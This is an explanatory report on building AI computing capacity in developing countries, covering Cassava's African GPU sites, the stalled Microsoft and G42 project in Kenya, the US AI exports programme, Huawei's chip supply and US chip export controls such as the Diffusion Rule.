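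Cassava buys the GPUs, runs them and rents them out. It also sells access to finished AI models, including some from Anthropic and Google, through an exchange it launched in November 2025. TelecomTV's *Cassava gives its AI factories a local flavour* mentions mobile operators and software developers as intended customers. The article also quotes a manager at South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a public research body that works with Cassava.

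NVIDIA is also a shareholder in Cassava, which announced the investment in October 2025 in Econet's *Cassava Technologies Secures Investment to Accelerate Growth* (2025). TechCabal's *NVIDIA invests in Cassava Technologies to tap Africa's fast-growing digital economy* notes that the amount is undisclosed. Cassava's other investors include Google, the British and Finnish governments' development-finance companies and a fund of the African Export-Import Bank, according to APA News' *Cassava Technologies Secures Investment to Accelerate Growth*.

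NVIDIA partly owns Cassava, one of its customers, and some of the money it invested may come back as orders for chips. It is impossible to tell how much, because Cassava planned to spend the investment on data centres, cloud platforms and digital services in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, not just on GPUs. It is also unclear whether the stake gives NVIDIA any say over who rents the chips. Google's position is a little odd too, because it owns part of a company that competes with its own cloud.

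Cassava's announcements are easy to misread because they first give numbers as plans and later repeat them as if the chips had arrived. The table lists the main statements in order.

| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Cassava may invest up to $720 million in five countries, with 3,000 GPUs in South Africa by June |
| November 2025 | Masiyiwa says that 12,000 GPUs are on their way to five sites |
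| March 2026 | Cassava has an AI data centre in South Africa and plans for Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco |
| November 2026 | The Cape Town site has more than 2,000 GPUs, and the other sites are still plans |

The June 2025 target of 3,000 GPUs comes from a TechCentral interview with Cassava's chief executive, Hardy Pemhiwa. A year and a half later, the head of Africa Data Centres, Boyd Chislett, gave the figure as more than 2,000, according to Bannier's *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*. That could mean 3,000, but the company would probably have said so if it had reached its target, so the accounts that treat the 3,000 GPUs as delivered are probably mistaken.

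Masiyiwa's statement about the 12,000 GPUs differed even more from what happened later. In his speech, which Bannier (2025) covered in *Africa Tech Festival*, he said Cassava was already distributing them. If the only working site has a little over 2,000, the company has installed about a sixth of the total. He also said NVIDIA had told him there were only 80 GPUs in Africa. That can't include every kind of GPU, since ordinary gaming computers have them, and he did not explain which ones NVIDIA had counted.

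The $720 million is also planned spending. The Herald Ghana (2026) describes it as the projected cost of the processors and supporting infrastructure over several years. Divided by 12,000, it comes to $60,000 per GPU, which is more than the price of a chip because it also covers servers, networking and other equipment. Microsoft's budget for India is about 24 times as large as Cassava's for all five countries.

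Cassava seems to have had no trouble finding customers for its first site. Vinay Hiralall, a sales executive at its subsidiary Liquid C2, told Bannier that capacity had filled up sooner than the company expected. TechTrendsKE's *Cassava AI Factories in Africa* had earlier reported that African developers and researchers reserved much of the site in advance. Both accounts come from the company, though, and reserved chips aren't necessarily in use. Full use of 2,000 GPUs also doesn't show that Africa has enough paying customers for 12,000.

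A second South African site, in Johannesburg, has space for a 20-megawatt installation but no confirmed date for construction or opening. Ziaad Suleman, who runs Cassava in South Africa and Botswana, hopes to make progress within a year if money and other priorities allow. The rollout is far behind the plan TechTrendsKE had reported, which was for five sites within about a year.

Cassava nevertheless hopes to have 40,000 GPUs by 2030, about 20 times what it has in Cape Town. Chislett thinks they would need more than 100 megawatts, or at least 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU including its share of cooling and other equipment. At $60,000 each, the GPUs would cost $2.4 billion. Suleman called the 40,000 target an aspiration and said it would depend on customers and changes in technology.

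In November 2026 Cassava was seeking up to $1 billion from investors in the United States and the Middle East, mostly to buy GPUs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources warned that the talks might fail. At the earlier cost per GPU, including infrastructure, the full $1 billion would pay for about 16,700 GPUs, but some of it would go into Cassava's existing fibre and data centres instead.

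Smaller local companies split the work among more parties. In August 2026 the Johannesburg cloud provider Stratos Lab and three partners began installing more than 400 of NVIDIA's B300 chips in South Africa. The Dubai integrator ECOBLOX is helping to assemble the system, a Taiwanese manufacturer supplies the servers, and Digital Parks Africa provides the colocation space. Tech.Africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026) notes that the partners gave no opening date or investment figure. It also raises the question of how much of the capacity African customers will buy and how much the partners will rent to people abroad.

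### State-backed national projects

The term "state-backed" covers very different kinds of government support for AI data centres. In India, for example, subsidies under the IndiaAI Mission give the government influence over prices and who gets cheap access, but private companies still own the machines.

In Malaysia the government's help was more political. Jensen Huang, who led NVIDIA at the time, met Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim in December 2023 and held talks with the Malaysian conglomerate YTL on the same trip. That month YTL and NVIDIA announced a $4.3 billion plan for AI infrastructure. By late 2025 YTL had an AI data centre running in Kulai, in the southern state of Johor, according to The Business Times.

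Huang pitched governments in the region on "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should own the computing power behind its AI. YTL's system fits this idea in one sense, because a Malaysian company owns and operates it. But YTL is a private-sector company that needs to make a profit, so the government can't assume that the chips will be available when a ministry wants them. If the government wants priority for hospitals or universities, it has to negotiate that in a contract or require it by law.

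A project has also opened in Armenia, where Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan and the American chargé d'affaires attended the launch of a data centre by the cloud company Firebird. NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia* presents the site as a way for countries to develop AI for their own languages and industries. Pashinyan's attendance is a sign of political support, which can help with permits and electricity, but it doesn't show that the state paid for anything or will get to use the chips.

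### Microsoft and G42 in Kenya

Some deals bring in a company from a third country to provide the money or build the site. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion package for Kenya during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. The American and Emirati governments helped draft its letter of intent.

G42 was to arrange the initial $1 billion and, with local partners, build a data centre at Olkaria, an area of geothermal power stations in the Rift Valley. The site would run Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for customers across East Africa. The announcement did not specify who would own the processors. Even if G42 had paid for the building, Microsoft would have had the most direct power to cut a customer off, because it controls Azure accounts.

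This arrangement suited both companies. Microsoft would get a new cloud region without providing all the capital, and G42 would get a project outside the Gulf. It also suited the US government, which wanted an alternative to Chinese technology in Africa. Microsoft had just invested $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed to give up its Chinese holdings and remove Huawei equipment. G42 also needed American export licences for advanced chips in its own country, so it had good reasons to stay on good terms with the US government.

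Kenya's government promised a "cloud-first" policy that would permit and encourage public bodies to move their data and computing to the cloud. It also promised a "trusted data zone", where data from other countries could be stored in Kenya but remain under those countries' laws. Neither promise obliged the government to buy a fixed amount of computing power, and this omission later became the centre of the dispute.

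In May 2026 unnamed people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Microsoft and G42 had asked the government to pay for a certain amount of data center capacity every year. The talks broke down when the government could not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). The companies declined to comment, so they have not publicly explained what they asked for or why.

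Ruto said that the problem was electricity, and that Kenya would have to "switch off half the country" to power the data centre. Semafor concluded in *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) that the project was unlikely to go ahead. Two Kenyan officials disagreed. John Tanui, the top civil servant at the information ministry, said that talks were continuing and that the scale of the project still needed work, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling*. Philip Thigo, the government's technology envoy, said that people had misread Ruto's remark and that it was about the need to generate more electricity, as Lusige (2026) reports in *Kenya's Ksh.129B Microsoft Data Centre project still on, Ambassador Thigo clarifies*.

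Ruto was close to right about the full campus, but not about the first phase. The plan was to start with about 100 megawatts and eventually reach 1,000. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center* puts Kenya's installed capacity at 3,000 to 3,200 megawatts and its record peak demand at 2,444. The full campus would therefore need power equal to about 41 percent of peak demand. The first phase would need about 4 percent, which is a tenth of the output of the Olkaria plants but would hardly have required blackouts across half the country.

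The payment dispute therefore better explains why the first phase did not start, while electricity is a serious obstacle to the full campus. The two problems are connected, because a developer that expects to build 1,000 megawatts wants to know that there will be enough customers, and a government that can't supply the power has little reason to guarantee payments for it. Neither side has published the sum Microsoft requested, so it is hard to judge whether the demand was unreasonable.

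By September 2026 the data centre was still unbuilt, and Microsoft had not said whether it would go ahead (Whitehead, 2026, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*). In October Microsoft reportedly told staff in Nairobi that it was closing the engineering operations of its Africa Development Centre there (Whitehead, 2026, *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations*). This doesn't necessarily affect the data centre, but the 2024 package had promised that developers from the Africa Development Centre would mentor Kenyan start-ups, and that part of the package now looks doubtful too.

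### Money, electricity and guaranteed customers

The cost of an idle chip helps explain Microsoft's demand for guaranteed payments. Suppose a company spends $60,000 on each GPU and its infrastructure, as in Cassava's plan, and uses them for five years. Even if customers rent the GPU all the time, the company has to charge $1.37 an hour to recover the purchase. Interest of 10 percent a year on the full sum adds about 68 cents. Electricity for 2.5 kilowatts, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds another 25 cents.

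cost per rented hour = (purchase cost per year + interest per year) ÷ hours rented per year + electricity per hour

The total is $2.30 an hour, a little below the world price of $2.50 to $3 that the Indian minister gave. If customers use the GPU only half the time, the purchase and interest cost twice as much per rented hour, and the total rises to about $4.36. This rough calculation leaves out staff costs and assumes that the company pays off none of the loan early. Still, the total depends much more on how much customers use the GPU than on the price of electricity, since doubling the electricity price would add only 25 cents.

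This is why lenders and developers like long contracts with reliable customers. The industry calls such a contract an offtake agreement, a term borrowed from power stations and mines, whose owners also sell their output before they build. In Kenya, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, the customers would have been public bodies. Such an agreement moves the risk of idle chips from the company to taxpayers, because the government pays whether or not its ministries need the chips. It may still be paying after newer chips have made the old ones poor value.

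India's subsidies divide the risk differently, because the government pays for computing that approved projects request. That protects the public budget if few people apply, but it leaves companies with the cost of idle chips. Firms in a poorer country with fewer other customers might not accept that risk. Kenya could perhaps have offered a smaller guarantee for the first phase only, with more to follow if ministries used the service.

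The cost of borrowing is another reason outside investors matter so much. In the calculation above, interest at 20 percent instead of 10 would raise the cost of a fully used GPU from $2.30 to about $2.99 an hour, at the top of the world price range. Development-finance bodies can help if they accept lower returns than commercial lenders. Popa suggests that Gulf investors may see Africa as a way to spread their risk, after data centres in the Gulf became targets in the conflict involving the United States, Israel and Iran. MTN, Africa's largest mobile operator, has a data-centre venture with an investor from the United Arab Emirates and plans sites in South Africa and Nigeria.

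The price of electricity matters less than whether a site can get enough of it and whether the building can handle so much in one place. Digital Parks Africa's site has 24 megawatts of utility capacity. At Cassava's 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, the 400 chips from Stratos Lab would need only about 1 megawatt. The site has plenty of power for this cluster, so the harder task is delivering it to a few tightly packed racks and removing the heat. At the same rate, 40,000 GPUs would need more than four times the site's capacity.

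One way to limit all these risks is to build in stages. In Egypt, Cassava is working with Vodafone Business and the engineering company Elsewedy Electric on a data centre that should have 20 megawatts of capacity within three years and could later grow to 200. The partners share the investment and can see how many customers they get before expanding. Egypt's communications ministry expects about $200 million of foreign investment in the first stage, according to The Herald Ghana. The $1 billion reported in headlines is for the full 200 megawatts, which has no completion date.

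## Why does the United States promote these exports, and could China supply the chips instead?

The US government backed Microsoft's Kenyan project partly as an alternative to Chinese technology, and it now has a national export programme with the same purpose. Supporters of promoting exports argue that customers who start with American chips and cloud services tend to stay with them, and that customers whom the United States turns away will buy from China. The second claim is true of some products and much less true of others.

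### The case for promotion

The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued in July 2025 that the first cloud supplier can keep a customer for years and sell it other products. A ministry that moves its records to an American cloud trains its staff on that system and buys software that works with it. To leave, it would have to pay for new infrastructure, software and training all at once.

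Carnegie expects foreign sales to help pay for American research and give American companies more influence on other countries' rules for data security and AI safety. The US government would also see more of how people use AI abroad, and could cut off an adversary if necessary. Carnegie wants the government to concentrate on cloud services and AI models, partly because a cloud company can limit a customer's computing power at any time.

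In *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, the America First Policy Institute expects American standards to spread along with American technology. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that decisions built into a system at the start tend to outlast the original contract.

The claim about loyal customers is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Carnegie gives no figures for how often governments or companies change cloud supplier. It also reports that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek can run on both NVIDIA's and Huawei's chips, so customers who use models like these can change hardware more easily. Switching is probably hardest for customers who rely on cloud services or on programs written specifically for NVIDIA's chips.

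Host countries may see the same dependence as a risk. NYU DRI's *America's AI Export Strategy* warns that the United States will push partners towards Chinese suppliers if it dismisses their wish to regulate and tax technology themselves.

Some supporters of promoting chip exports also favor export controls. In May 2025, the Trump administration was preparing to replace the Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's system of country tiers for AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of tiers and doing more to stop smuggling to China, but warned that excessive control would shut American companies out of major markets.

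### How the American AI Exports Program works

The programme began with Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order directed the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" packages of American AI, from chips to finished applications. Commerce launched the programme that October, according to the law firm Baker Botts, but companies could not apply until April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. The administration has since renamed it the American SI Exports Program, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", its term for AI.

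Companies apply in groups, or consortia. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that offers a complete package without having a particular buyer in mind. The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each package must cover five layers:

1. hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers, networking and cloud services
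2. tools that collect, clean and label data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and the systems around them
5. applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming.

A package for hospitals in Manila, for example, might combine NVIDIA servers, software that tidies up patient records, a language model, protection against hackers and a program that drafts doctors' notes. An American "anchor member" leads the consortium and submits the application. Foreign companies can join, and a local company can install and maintain the system without being a member.

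The rule on American content applies to the hardware. If at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, Commerce presumes that the package has enough American content. For hardware worth $100 million, that means at least $51 million of American inputs, assembly and related services. It is unclear how much of an H100's price would count, since TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. Commerce can still accept a package below 51 percent or reject one that meets the threshold.

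The rules on models are stricter. Americans must normally own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. An American company can also qualify by installing, adapting and supporting someone else's open-weight model, which anyone can download. But Commerce will not accept an open-weight model from a company in a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The package therefore can't include DeepSeek's models or Alibaba's Qwen, even if the buyer prefers them and they would run on American chips.

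Chinese companies cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners either. Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) calls the exclusion of Chinese companies and technology "near total". This could be awkward for a telecoms company that is majority-owned by Chinese shareholders, or for a buyer that wants to keep a Chinese contractor.

Commerce can make an exception and let a foreign company provide most of the hardware or the AI model in a package for that company's home country, if it decides that this serves the American national interest. It calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise". In principle, YTL could be the main hardware supplier in a package for Malaysia, but not in one for Indonesia.

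### What a consortium gets

The U.S. Department of Commerce puts successful packages on what it calls a menu, which American officials show to foreign governments and companies. Its *AI Consortia* lists the main benefits as introductions to foreign officials, faster processing of export licences and priority access to federal financing. Under the call for proposals, priority access to financing means only that Commerce refers a consortium to the agencies that lend money, and each agency then applies its own rules. A consortium is not guaranteed a loan, a licence or a customer.

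Faster licensing may be the most useful benefit. Mondaq mentions reports of large backlogs and staff departures at the Commerce Department, so priority in the queue could save a company months. That priority became more valuable in November 2026, when a new rule required licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*.

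The rule came out on 15 November, and Commerce announced the first consortia the next day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the department's aim as spreading American technology for legitimate business while keeping it from people who threaten national security. These aims are compatible if officials can tell the two groups apart. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said two weeks later that "trustworthy entities" would keep getting American technology.

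The Commerce Department chose 33 consortia. It received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), so about two in five had succeeded by then. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that 19 companies lead the 33 consortia, with several leading more than one.

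A second route opened for applications on 30 November. Companies can now form an "on-demand" consortium for a single deal and offer only the layers it requires. This probably suits developing countries better. A South African university that already has good data and software may want only chips, and few ministries are likely to buy five layers at once from one group of suppliers.

### What developing countries have been offered

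Every consortium had to name a target market in its application, but that market can be a whole region or the world, and the consortium doesn't need a buyer there. A package aimed at Africa therefore doesn't show that anyone plans to build in Ghana. Announced deals are better evidence of such plans, and the clearest examples in developing countries come from Trump's visit to Manila in November 2026.

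The United States and the Philippines agreed to cooperate on supplying American technology for a Philippine "sovereign cloud", a cloud service under the country's own control. Tulsa Today's *Historic Economic Deals In Asia* (2026), which reprints the White House's announcement, gives no price for this. The Philippine defence department also announced a $37 million contract with an American company for AI-based support and committed to a $63 million modernisation of its own cloud. These two items come to less than 1 percent of the $17 billion in deals that the White House announced for the trip, most of which was for passenger aircraft.

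The two governments describe the Malaysian deal differently. The White House said that an American consortium would build a sovereign cloud for the Malaysian government (Stan, 2026, *‘Whoever wins SI wins’*). Malaysia's communications regulator said only that American companies might take part. Malaysia will decide on the design, suppliers and operation, and any American company will have to go through the normal purchasing process (The Business Times, *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*). The United States is offering $50 million, about a tenth of the 2 billion ringgit ($486 million) that Malaysia had already budgeted.

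Malaysia wants this cloud partly to keep classified and personal data beyond the reach of foreign laws. The regulator said the data would remain in the country's "possession, custody and control". The US CLOUD Act uses almost the same words to define which data American companies must hand over. So the Malaysian government may accept American equipment but will probably be reluctant to let an American company run the system.

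Stan also mentions a data centre in Brunei worth nearly $1 billion, but Brunei is a high-income country, and the state-backed telecoms company there had only said it intended to award the contract. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a much larger agreement, which allows exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips. At least in these announcements, a country that can pay gets large quantities of computing power, while developing countries get smaller contracts and promises of cooperation.

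### What China already sells

Chinese companies are strong competitors in cloud services. In South-East Asia they typically charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones, according to Carnegie. Government support and fierce competition between Chinese companies with similar products both contribute to the difference. Carnegie also reports that Chinese state banks often lend to risky borrowers without demanding economic reforms, although bad debts may now be making them more careful.

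Finance could matter more than the chips. In Kenya, a cheap loan or a supplier willing to accept the risk of idle machines might have settled the dispute over guaranteed payments, but a faster chip would not have. Carnegie compares the $8.4 billion that the US Export-Import Bank authorised in 2024 with the World Bank's $117.5 billion, and suggests working with the World Bank because American agencies don't have enough money.

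Chinese AI models are cheap as well. Many of the best are open-weight, so a company in Lagos can download one and pay only for the computing power to run it. Alibaba says its Qwen3 models support 119 languages and dialects, while Meta's Llama 4 supports 12. Carnegie isn't sure the Chinese models are much better at languages, but the number shows that Alibaba wants customers in developing countries.

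CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) reports that Huawei and Alibaba were marketing an "AI in a box" for countries with less technical expertise. They describe it as a bundle of Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and pre-trained models. This is close to the American idea of a full-stack package, but the marketing doesn't show how many the companies can deliver.

### Could Huawei supply enough chips?

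Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to NVIDIA's. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the Ascend 910C could carry out about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of about 12,500 and makes it about four-fifths as fast as an H100, though NVIDIA already had much faster chips by then. SemiAnalysis also calculated that Huawei's large 910C system used more than twice as much electricity per operation as NVIDIA's equivalent, which is a disadvantage in countries where electricity is scarce. An Ascend chip may still be good enough to run an ordinary chatbot.

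The bigger question is how many chips China can make. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would deliver most or all of them to companies in China. Carnegie concluded a month later that China could not make enough AI chips even for itself, because export controls kept it from buying the best manufacturing equipment. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which is more than Kessler's maximum.

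Even the lower figure is large compared with demand in many developing countries. Cassava's Cape Town site has about 1 percent of that number of chips, and the company's full plan for 12,000 GPUs would take 6 percent. The Chinese government could decide that influence in Africa was worth that many chips, even if Chinese companies were short of them.

In India, however, the large projects announced total 5 gigawatts, enough for about 2 million chips at the 2.5 kilowatts per GPU that Cassava expects. That is ten times Kessler's limit for 2025 and more than three times Huawei's reported plan for 2026. China could not have replaced American suppliers on that scale without leaving its own AI companies with almost nothing.

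The claim that refusing a customer sends it to China is most convincing for small projects that mainly run existing models. It is weakest for huge clusters, which would also be the most useful to a Chinese company that wanted to train an advanced model in a third country. Supporters of promotion can therefore use the claim to argue for selling a few thousand chips to Kenya, but it gives much less support to approving every large data centre to keep Huawei from getting the order. The claim could be stronger for large clusters if Huawei's output has grown faster than these figures imply.

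### American pressure and Chinese controls

Buyers also have to consider American law. On 13 May 2025, BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It argued that Huawei had probably designed the chips with American software, or had them made with American equipment, without the necessary licence. The US can punish anyone who knowingly uses a product made in breach of its export controls, even outside the United States. BIS first announced that using the chips "anywhere in the world" broke the rules, but then softened this to a warning that it might.

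Six days after the warning, a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would install 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend equipment by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement about a day later, and Huawei said that it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. It is unclear whether American pressure stopped a real deal or the minister announced one that nobody had agreed to. Either way, the episode is not evidence that Malaysia deployed Huawei's chips, although people sometimes cite it as such.

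The warning is most effective against companies that need American technology. A cloud company that rents out NVIDIA chips would risk a great deal by adding a few Ascend servers, but a company that can't get NVIDIA chips has less to lose. Refusing to supply a company therefore makes the warning less effective against it. This is a good argument for promoting exports, whether or not Huawei can match NVIDIA's output.

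China may restrict supply too. In October 2026 it drafted export controls on AI technology. Depending on the final version, buyers who turn to China to avoid American licences could need Chinese permission for some products instead.

### Is the exports programme the right way to compete?

Even supporters of export promotion doubt that the programme will change much. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) accept its strategic logic but worry that the government will take credit for deals companies would have made anyway. They want officials to use the programme to pursue American foreign policy goals. They judge it against what would have happened without the government's help, which can't be determined from a list of 33 consortia.

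Salesforce, an American business software company, has a package on the export list, but it says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). It clearly knows how to find foreign customers. A smaller supplier that has never negotiated with an African government might benefit much more from an introduction.

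The call for proposals partly answers this criticism. Commerce generally favours markets where there is real demand and where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and a rival from a country of concern. But it can accept a package for any foreign market. Defenders can also reply that faster licensing helps even an experienced exporter. Testing that would require Commerce to publish how long licences take with and without a place in the programme, and which deals American companies won because officials stepped in.

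The programme also spreads its support widely, whereas Carnegie argued in July 2025 that the United States lacks the money to compete with China everywhere and should concentrate on a handful of important markets, such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Under Carnegie's proposal, American agencies would help companies adapt their products to local needs and offer better loans. In return, the host government would help enforce export controls, protect its data centres and remove Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems.

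Carnegie deliberately kept this list of demands short. Many countries already have Chinese telecoms networks, and their governments won't replace them all to get a data centre. Demanding a complete break with China would probably end the talks. Carnegie accepts that large countries such as Brazil and Indonesia will take American chips and keep buying from China, because insisting on exclusive loyalty could leave the United States with small partners like Costa Rica and Uruguay and without the largest markets. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided that American officials can check whether the host keeps its commitments.

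The United States has since moved in a different direction on two of Carnegie's five suggested countries, and now requires companies to get licences to send advanced AI chips to Brazil and Indonesia. Sales can still go ahead, and officials could use the requirement to bargain for the commitments Carnegie wanted. But the immediate result for buyers is more paperwork and a longer wait, while a Chinese competitor may be offering a lower price and a loan.

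## How did US export rules treat developing countries before November 2026?

Before November 2026, a company in Kenya, India or Brazil could normally buy advanced AI chips without an American licence, unless its parent company was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Biden administration tried to change this with the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited AI chip exports to almost every developing country. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply.

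### The China controls and their extension

The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They applied to China and Macau, and were meant to slow China's military modernisation and limit its use of AI for surveillance. They covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Chinese companies could still buy the H800, which had slower connections. Buyers in Nairobi or Mumbai did not need a licence, even for an H100.

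BIS closed this gap in October 2023. Its new rule, in force from 17 November, dropped the test of connection speed and required licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some weaker chips with high performance for their area. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The rule also covered many more countries. Akin's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) counts 22 under a US arms embargo, including China, and another 24 where the Commerce Department feared that chips would be diverted to forbidden countries or users.

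Licensing now depended on the buyer's location. BIS would normally refuse applications for embargoed countries such as Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Somalia. Buyers in the other 24 countries, which included parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, needed a licence but could expect to get one under a "presumption of approval". Kenya, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Nigeria and Brazil were on neither list, so most buyers there still needed no licence.

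Companies from restricted countries were the exception and now needed a licence wherever they were. BIS was worried that Chinese companies were "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to keep training their models. It would therefore probably refuse a licence to a Chinese company that wanted H100s for a data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor could order them without one. The rule did not clearly stop the Malaysian company from renting its chips to the Chinese one. According to Akin, BIS asked for public comments on how to deal with cloud services and how to decide where a company has its headquarters.

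The controls may also have affected buyers who didn't need a licence. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the 2022 rules were so complex that small companies, and even large foreign ones, would "over-comply" and turn down legitimate sales. BIS denied that only a few experts could understand the rules, but it simplified some of the calculations. The concern seems reasonable for small orders, because a supplier that has to pay a lawyer to check an unfamiliar customer in Ghana may decide that a sale of 50 chips isn't worth it.

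### Approving data centres in advance

In October 2024, BIS created a way for data centres to get approval in advance, so that they would not have to wait for a separate licence for each shipment of chips. An approved company, called a validated end user, could receive chips for a particular site, but had to keep records and let American officials inspect them. FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which copies part of a later BIS rule, gives one argument for the scheme, which is that advanced AI could improve access to health care, education and food.

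The scheme was useful only in countries where buyers needed a licence. It could save time for a data centre in Kazakhstan, but not for one in Kenya, which didn't need a licence. BIS reorganised the scheme after just over three months, when the Diffusion Rule required licences almost everywhere.

### The Diffusion Rule's three tiers

BIS published the Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. For the first time, exports of the best AI chips would need a licence or other authorisation whatever their destination.

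The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the rule as a way to keep AI development from moving abroad and to have other countries' AI run on American technology. BIS added that the most advanced models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, attack computer systems or carry out mass surveillance.

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains the strategy behind the limits. American officials could not watch every data centre in the world, but if each country had fewer spare chips, fewer could end up in China. The rule would also keep most countries about a generation behind the leading AI developers.

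AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, lists the countries in each tier and the limits. The top tier was the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could import as many chips as they wanted, after some paperwork. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, where BIS would normally refuse a licence. The middle tier was every other country, including India, Kenya, Brazil, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

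No developing country was in the top tier. A company from one could not avoid the restrictions by building in a top-tier country, because BIS also considered where the company was headquartered. An Indian cloud company with a data centre in Ireland, for example, would not have qualified for the exemption that an Irish company could use.

### The cap and the low-volume exception

Each middle-tier country got the same allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached the cap and refuse them after that. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the cap. A government that gave the United States suitable assurances could get up to twice as much, or about 99,800 H100s, but the rule listed no such country when it was published.

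The cap did not depend on population, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same allowance as Botswana, with about 2.5 million. Many countries would have run out of money long before they reached the cap. Buying 49,900 GPUs would cost about $3 billion at the $60,000 per GPU in Cassava's plan, which includes infrastructure.

Under the low-volume exception, a company could import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These chips did not count towards the country's cap. BIS counted all subsidiaries of the same parent together, so a company could not multiply its allowance by setting up new ones. The exception would have covered the roughly 1,290 H100s needed to train a Brazilian or Mexican model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in 90 days.

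Both limits were less generous than they look because newer chips have a higher TPP. CSIS calculated that the country cap would allow only about 22,000 of NVIDIA's B200 chips or 13,200 GB300s. Under the low-volume exception, a company could import about 740 B200s or 450 GB300s. Each new generation would have reduced the number of chips a country could import, although each chip would also have done more work.

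### Validated companies

Companies that wanted more could apply to become validated end users. The Diffusion Rule divided the scheme into universal and national versions.

A universal validated end user had to have its headquarters in a top-tier country. This version suited hyperscalers such as Microsoft, which could use one authorisation for data centres in many countries. But the company could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and at most 7 percent in any one of those countries. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. If it owned the equivalent of 1 million H100s, it could put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them. Those 70,000 would have exceeded a country's whole cap, but BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms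 that they would not have counted towards it.

A national validated end user could have its headquarters in a middle-tier country, but it needed a separate authorisation for each country where it wanted to build. Each company had a separate limit in each country, which rose over time. By 2027, one company could have more than six times the ordinary cap for the whole country.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Counts towards the country's cap? |
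|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million per company per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025–27 | 49,900 | Yes |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million per company per country | 40,000 | No |
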